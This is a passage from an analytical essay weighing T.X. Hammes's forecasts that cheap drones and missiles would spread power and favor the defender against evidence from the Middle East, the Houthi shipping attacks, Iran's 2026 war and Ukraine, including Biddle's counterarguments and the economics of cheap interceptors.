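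If Iran supplies the missiles that a militia fires, then power has spread from the United States to Iran more than from states to armed groups. The United States also has more options in that case than the Cato paper implied. It can intercept shipments or threaten and bargain with the sponsor, none of which works against a group that buys everything online.

**Armed groups without a sponsor** have mostly used short-range commercial drones. The main example in the Hoover paper is the Islamic State (ISIS), the jihadist organization that held much of Iraq and Syria from 2014. By January 2017 it was flying at least one drone mission a day over the forces fighting it. To do this it needed a special unit that kept detailed records so it could improve, and it also controlled territory at the time. Hammes conceded in 2017 that such groups might not be able to get long-range autonomous drones for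 a few years.

Hammes's argument is weakest on individuals, whom he expected to own whole swarms. A hobbyist can buy or print several drones, but Hammes's later examples of small-scale misuse involve criminals who smuggled goods, watched for police or harassed an FBI team. Such uses cause real problems for the police but come nowhere near the military power of a state.

### Bases, ports and host countries

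Hammes expected the United States to lose its immunity from attack, which had mainly meant that enemies could not reach American forces on their way to a war. Troops and supplies had passed safely through foreign ports and airports to large, well-known bases. He expected longer-range weapons to threaten all of these places, and eventually ports and airfields in the United States itself. Voters might then object to a distant war, even if they noticed only higher import prices.

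His main illustration is a hypothetical about Kuwait, through which much of the American support for Iraq passed. ISIS shows Kuwait that it can hit an airliner parked at the country's international airport, and promises not to hit one if Kuwait withdraws landing rights from the countries helping Iraq. ISIS could succeed without attacking American forces if it made Kuwait value its airport more than its usefulness to the United States. To reassure its hosts, the United States would have to protect important civilian targets in every country it passed through. In the Hoover paper, Hammes extended the threat to Germany.

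The hypothetical shows well why a few cheap weapons could have large political effects, but it makes coercion look too easy. Kuwait would give in only if it believed that ISIS would keep its promise, and it had little reason to trust a group that wanted to overthrow the Gulf monarchies. A threatened government may also become more dependent on its protector. A state such as Iran, which has to live with its neighbors after a war, could make a more believable promise.

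Iran tried something like this in 2026. During 39 days of war with the United States and Israel, it launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones against countries in the region, as Scharre reported in Foreign Affairs. Civilian targets were also hit. According to Kasapoğlu, Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, and debris damaged another in Bahrain, disrupting financial and consumer services. The Gulf states helped shoot down the incoming missiles and drones, but defending their own territory is a much easier decision than letting American aircraft attack from it, which was the choice Hammes had in mind.

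The military side of his warning came true more clearly. In 2016 he wrote that tankers and airborne radar planes would be especially hard to protect on the ground. Iranian attacks destroyed an E-3 radar plane, of which the United States now has only 15, and struck five KC-135 tankers and several ground radars. Seven American service members died. By Scharre's account, though, these aircraft were hit by missiles rather than by the small autonomous drones Hammes had described. The United States still carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but its bases were no longer safe.

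### His forecasts against the record

Few of Hammes's predictions have dates. The clearest is from July 2014, when he wrote that "within the decade" US forces should expect drone attacks "on every combat deployment". By 2024 this was largely true in the Middle East. Iran-backed militias attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than a hundred times with drones and rockets in late 2023 and early 2024, and in January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. "Every" was too strong, as the troops who left Afghanistan in 2021 had faced far more roadside bombs than drones. But few officials in 2014 expected drone attacks to become nearly so common.

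The Cato paper also predicted, without giving a date, that many states and even insurgent or terrorist groups would be able to strike at intercontinental range. No armed group has yet done this with a drone or a missile. The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital and much of its north, have probably come closest. In July 2024 one of their drones flew roughly 2,000 kilometers to Tel Aviv and killed a man. Tel Aviv is far outside their own war, as Hammes expected, but the flight was well short of an Atlantic crossing. The Houthis govern millions of people and receive Iranian weapons, so they resemble a small state more than a terrorist cell.

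Hammes underestimated how much these weapons could disrupt trade. He wrote in 2016 that sea drones launched from the shore could not stop trade through a strait, although damage to a few ships would sharply raise insurance rates. From November 2023 the Houthis attacked more than 100 merchant ships with missiles, drones and explosive boats. They sank only a handful, but most of the large container lines abandoned the Red Sea and sailed around Africa. American warships shot down many of the weapons, and American aircraft bombed Yemen for weeks in 2025, but most of those companies did not return. Iran disrupted trade even more in 2026. Scharre wrote in June, more than two months after the fighting stopped, that Iran still had a stranglehold over the Strait of Hormuz.

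## Whether cheap weapons in large numbers favor the defender

Iran and the Houthis stopped much of the shipping off their coasts without capturing any territory. Hammes thinks cheap weapons are better suited to this kind of obstruction than to conquest. In a 2016 paper for the Cato Institute, he suggested that drone swarms might make defense the dominant form of warfare on land, at sea, in the air and in space. He meant tactical dominance, in which attacking takes much greater resources than defending. He compared this to the period from 1863 to 1917, when armies could cheaply kill anyone in range who moved above ground, and so ended up in trenches.

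### The return of mass

Hammes also predicted in 2016 that mass, or strength through numbers, would return to the battlefield. Since the 1980s the United States had relied on precision to defeat mass, and small allied forces had twice beaten Iraq's much larger army. This approach becomes riskier when the opponent has far more weapons that are also precise.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, links the rise of cheap drones to mathematical models of combat, among them one that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength depends more on how many units it has than on how good each one is:

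*strength* = *effectiveness of each unit* × *number of units*²

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A force outnumbered ten to one would need units 100 times as effective to fight on equal terms. The law assumes that every unit can find and fire at every enemy unit. This was seldom true in real battles, but constant surveillance brings modern war closer to it.

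The law doesn't favor the defender, since an attacker can buy large numbers of drones too. Hammes therefore needed another reason to expect defense to dominate.

### Why attackers are easier to find

Hammes (2021), in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, argued that defenders have the advantage because attackers have to move. Moving troops and vehicles give off signals that satellites, drones and ground sensors can detect. Defenders can fight from prepared positions, watch with sensors that emit nothing, and stay hidden until they fire. Long-range weapons let them concentrate their fire while their troops stay dispersed, whereas terrain often forces attackers through narrow passages. Hammes thought a defender might soon launch hundreds or even thousands of loitering munitions, drones that circle while they search for a target, against each attack by a brigade.

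Missile launchers on land can hide among buildings and hills, while ships at sea are in the open. Land forces can also store more ammunition than ships. Their advantage is greatest in straits and shrinks with distance from the shore, because fewer land-based weapons can reach that far. Hammes expected attackers to keep the advantage in submarine warfare in the deep ocean. He thought the most promising way to attack at sea might be to use drones to lay mines in enemy ports.

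In the air, Hammes expected defenders to benefit from the danger to air bases and from lasers and microwave weapons. These weapons use a great deal of electricity, which a defender can draw from the national grid, while an attacker must carry a generator. This part of the argument is still mostly a forecast. In his 2026 slides for the National Defense University, Hammes notes that such weapons are limited by weather and by the time a laser needs to burn through its target. By then he was also more selective about where defense wins. He says it dominates on land and in the air, but calls the sea "mixed", space contested and cyber uncertain.

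Hammes limited the 2021 argument to wars between major powers. He also acknowledged an apparent counterexample from 2020, when Azerbaijan attacked Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh and won, largely with drones. By a count he later cited, drones certainly destroyed 563 of the 743 pieces of Armenian equipment lost. Hammes explained that offense can still dominate when the attacker has modern weapons and concepts and the defender relies on those of the last century. That is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test, because he can always explain a successful attack by saying that the defender was not modern enough.

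In 2016 Hammes treated defense dominance as a problem for the United States, whose forces mostly fight far from home. By 2021 he saw it as an opportunity, because China and Russia would have to cross borders and seize territory to dominate their regions, while the United States and its allies would only have to stop them. He proposed lining the islands between China and the Pacific, from Japan southward, with inexpensive missiles, drones and mines.

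### Striking and conquering

Cheap weapons do not necessarily favor the attacker, even if they let almost anyone hit an airfield a thousand kilometers away. They make it easier to strike, and also to deny an area, which means making it too dangerous for an enemy to move through. They make it harder to take and hold ground, because soldiers must first cross an area that the defender can deny. Hammes allowed for this in 2021 when he wrote that attackers will have to move if they want to do anything except strike.

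He also distinguished dominance, which lasts for the whole war, from a temporary advantage. A surprise strike on satellites or air bases may help the side that goes first, but the advantage fades if the victim can recover and hit back.

A country that is hard to conquer can still be vulnerable from the air, because power stations and airfields cannot disperse and hide as soldiers can. Hammes's claim that defense dominates in the air therefore seems too broad. In Ukraine, air defenses deter both sides from flying crewed aircraft far over the other's territory, but drones and missiles get through regularly. In 2023 Hammes cited a Ukrainian claim to be shooting down 80 percent of them. Losses on that scale would soon destroy a fleet of bombers, but an attacker with thousands of cheap drones can accept them.

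### The evidence from Ukraine

In a 2021 article, Hammes hoped that defense dominance would discourage aggression, since leaders are more willing to start wars when conquest looks easy. Russia's leaders, who evidently still thought conquest looked easy, launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months after the article appeared.

A year into the war, Hammes (2023) concluded in *Game-changers*, an Atlantic Council paper, that Ukraine had strengthened the defense by combining fast digital command networks, near-constant surveillance from commercial satellites and drones, and large numbers of precise weapons. Over 90 percent of each army's equipment dated from the twentieth century, so he was treating a small modern part of each force as a sign of what was coming. He wrote that attacking would cost much more, though it would not necessarily become impossible, and that the tactical defense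 might gain an advantage, "perhaps even dominance". The paper's sponsors included the satellite company Maxar and an American branch of the Israeli arms maker Elbit, which both sell the kind of equipment he recommends.

In *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense*, Hammes (2025) wrote that the truth lay somewhere between offensive and defensive dominance. He is less cautious in his 2026 slides, where he describes a "no go zone" 30 to 40 kilometers deep and says drones accounted for 96 percent of the 35,000 Russians killed or wounded in March 2026. He gives no source for either figure.

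Other estimates of the drones' share are lower. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, says drone units cause over 80 percent of Russian casualties. He is a former Ukrainian defense minister, so his figure is not fully independent either. Bronk (2025), in *America's Drone Delusion*, put the share at up to 70 percent in some parts of the front. Bronk studies airpower at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. The share has probably risen since he wrote, and drones now clearly cause most casualties, but 96 percent looks like the top of the range.

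The depth of the zone is easier to reconcile. Bronk wrote that drones restrict movement within six to 12 miles (about 10 to 19 kilometers) of the front. Counting both sides of the line gives 20 to 38 kilometers, which is close to Hammes's figure if he measured it that way. But "no go" is an exaggeration. According to Zagorodnyuk, Russia has largely abandoned large formations and sends forward groups of a handful of soldiers, who advance little by little. Vehicles and large units can hardly enter the zone, but infantry can, with heavy casualties.

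The share of casualties caused by drones is also weak evidence of whether defense dominates. Bronk notes that drones took over some of artillery's work when its ammunition became scarce, so their share would have risen even if attacking had become no harder. The pace of Russia's advance is better evidence. Russia seized more than 42,000 square miles in the first month of its invasion but only about 2,000 in all of 2025, when it was the attacker almost everywhere.

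### Other explanations for the stalemate

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, doubts that the new weapons have made battle unusually deadly. He wrote in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023) that the tools are sometimes new but "the results they produce are mostly not". In *Back in the Trenches*, Biddle (2023) named Hammes among those who see a military revolution in Ukraine, and compared the war's losses with those of the world wars. Russia lost between 50 and 96 percent of its active tanks in the first 350 days, depending on the count. Germany lost 113 percent of its initial tank stock in 1943 and 122 percent in 1944, and Britain lost 98 percent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, yet few people concluded that the tank was obsolete. Ukrainian artillery, aided by drones, inflicted about eight casualties per hundred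 rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First.

These comparisons show that heavy losses alone do not make a weapon useless. They are weaker evidence that a country can afford to keep using it. Germany could lose more tanks in a year than it started with because its factories kept building them, but modern tanks take far longer and cost far more to replace. Biddle's artillery figure is also nearly three times the Second World War figure, although he sees it as part of a steady trend.

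Biddle's explanation is that armies adapt by spreading out, digging in and firing at the enemy to cover their own movements. By 1945 they had about a hundredth as many troops per square mile as nineteenth-century armies. One reason this works, he argued, is that a guided shell costing $100,000 is too expensive to fire at two soldiers in a foxhole. Dispersion still helps, but the cost of weapons no longer protects scattered soldiers in this way. Hammes prices a homemade attack drone at $500 to $1,000 in his slides, which makes even a single soldier worth attacking.

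Biddle also pointed out that attackers sometimes advanced quickly. Ukraine retook 2,300 square miles around Kharkiv in September 2022, and in both world wars the same weapons produced breakthroughs as well as stalemates. These cases are good evidence that technology does not make attack impossible, but Hammes had not claimed that it did. Biddle's examples from Ukraine all date from 2022, before small attack drones were common. A later case supports him better. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly defended border into Russia's Kursk region and took several hundred square miles within weeks. They lost nearly all of it by the following spring, partly because Russian drones attacked their supply road.

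The stalemate may have causes other than drones. The Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs* reports that Biddle thought the best explanation for the failure of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive was Russia's orthodox defense in depth. Such defenses, with several lines and reserves behind them, have always been hard to break. CNAS (2023) listed further causes, including Russia's willingness to take heavy losses, poorly coordinated Ukrainian attacks and late deliveries of Western weapons.

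Salinas and LeVay (2026) go further in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* They compare drones with medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because states could no longer train disciplined infantry. They argue that drones likewise thrive in Ukraine because Russia could not coordinate its infantry, armor, artillery and aircraft or win control of the air. Against a competent army, they say, drone operators would have to keep moving, and drones would become "deadly nuisances". Salinas and LeVay saw drones as revolutionary as recently as 2025, and they concede that Western analysts may be judging Russia by the wrong standard.

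Their argument explains the early failures around Kyiv better than it explains the years since, because Ukraine has also struggled to attack. Nobody can test it directly, because no army with control of the air and well-coordinated ground forces has yet attacked a defender with as many drones as Ukraine or Russia has. The United States controlled much of the air over Iran in 2026, but it did not try to conquer the country.

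Bronk questions how safe defenders are in their prepared positions. Each week Russian jets release hundreds of glide bombs, weighing 500 to 3,000 kilograms, from more than 40 miles behind the front. The bombs destroy deep bunkers that small drones cannot, and he thinks they, rather than drones, have kept Ukraine from holding key positions. This is a serious problem for Hammes because crewed aircraft are helping an attacker take ground. Glide bombs are fairly cheap and precise, so they fit his account of weapons better than his account of platforms.

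Bronk also argues that few lessons from the war apply to a conflict with China. The fighting would be mostly at sea and in the air, and American forces would have to cross thousands of miles to reach it, farther than small drones can fly. He notes that China has the world's largest drone industry but is concentrating on crewed aircraft, warships and advanced missiles. Yet he agrees that Taiwan could use hundreds of thousands of small drones against troops landing on its beaches, which is very close to what Hammes proposed in 2021. The two disagree mainly about which weapons the United States itself should use.

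### Revolution or evolution

CNAS concluded in 2024 that drones in Ukraine had not caused a revolution in military affairs, meaning changes in technology, concepts and organization that together alter how wars are fought. Their effects were mostly local, and each side quickly copied the other, so neither gained a decisive edge. Small drones could not match the explosive power of artillery, and their most important use was still to find targets for it. CNAS judged that drones made attacks "difficult but not impossible", almost the same as what Hammes had written the year before.

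Zagorodnyuk argues that a revolution in warfare is under way, though still in an early phase. He thinks it favors defense, at least for now, whereas earlier revolutions mostly favored attack. In his view, the sign of a revolution is that established ways of fighting stop working. Western armies expect to win control of the air and then maneuver safely beneath it. In Ukraine, keeping enemy jets away does not remove the drones flying a few hundred meters above the ground, so control of the upper air no longer makes movement safe.

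Part of this disagreement comes from the period studied. CNAS examined the early part of the war, when artillery still caused most casualties, and thought that more autonomous and better connected drones might one day be revolutionary. The rest is about what counts as evidence. Biddle looks at results such as losses and ground gained, while Zagorodnyuk looks at how armies organize and fight. Both could be right, because an army may have to change almost everything it does just to keep its losses at the historical level.

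Zagorodnyuk only partly supports Hammes's advice on procurement, which depends less on the label than on what happens to older weapons. Zagorodnyuk writes that Ukraine still relies on many capabilities besides drones and that new weapons do not make all the others redundant. Ledwidge, writing in The Conversation after the war in Ukraine had lasted longer than the First World War, likewise considers artillery indispensable to both sides.

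### Cheap interceptors

In his slides, Hammes lists the Sting, a $2,500 Ukrainian interceptor drone, beside a figure of 33,000 kills in March 2026. It is unclear whether that figure covers only the Sting or includes other interceptors. Most of the drones destroyed were probably small ones near the front, since Russia launched only about a quarter as many long-range drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities in all of May.

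A cheap interceptor reverses a calculation Hammes had relied on. In 2016 he wrote that defending bases against drones was possible but expensive compared with attacking them. That was still true in September 2025, when 19 Russian drones entered Poland and, according to Zagorodnyuk, cost far more to intercept than to build. Hammes prices an American Patriot interceptor at $3.4 million. His low estimate for an Iranian Shahed in 2023 was $20,000, the price of eight Sting interceptors. A defender that needs fewer than eight to stop one Shahed spends less than the attacker.

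A second model that Davis mentions, by the naval tactician Wayne Hughes, shows why this matters. In simplified form:

*targets lost* = (*weapons on target* − *weapons intercepted*) / *hits needed per target*

By Hammes's count, it takes an average of 1.2 cruise missiles to sink or disable a warship. A group of ships that can stop 20 missiles would therefore be unharmed by 20, but 26 would sink or disable about five ships. Large numbers help the attacker once they exceed what the defense can stop, and that limit is low when each interceptor costs millions. Cheap interceptors raise it. Because they are also small, smart and numerous, their success supports Hammes's belief in large numbers of cheap weapons and his belief that defense is gaining. But it weakens his claim that cheap attackers will overwhelm costly targets, because an air base with thousands of interceptors may survive, along with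 its expensive aircraft.

How much it weakens the claim depends on the target and the weapon. A base on land can keep a large stock of interceptors and connect them to a network of radars, while a ship far from home has only what it carries. Small interceptors cannot stop ballistic missiles or the jets that drop glide bombs. Attackers can respond with faster drones, but these cost more, and Zagorodnyuk already sees many systems in Ukraine becoming more sophisticated and expensive. In *The Digital War Is the New Reality* (2026), Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of Russia's general staff, and the analyst Ruslan Pukhov doubt that defenses will catch up soon. They expect the changes to deepen because the ability to use drones is growing faster than the ability to counter them.

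Interceptors could also help attackers. Hammes's defender relies on drones to spot and strike approaching troops, so an army that could shoot those drones down might be able to advance again. An essay for the Hoover Institution argues that tanks can recover their role in taking ground if armies regain control of the air and protect vehicles against drones. It compares Ukraine's drone-hunting units to the fighter aircraft of the First World War, which appeared after reconnaissance planes made it hard to hide anything behind the front.
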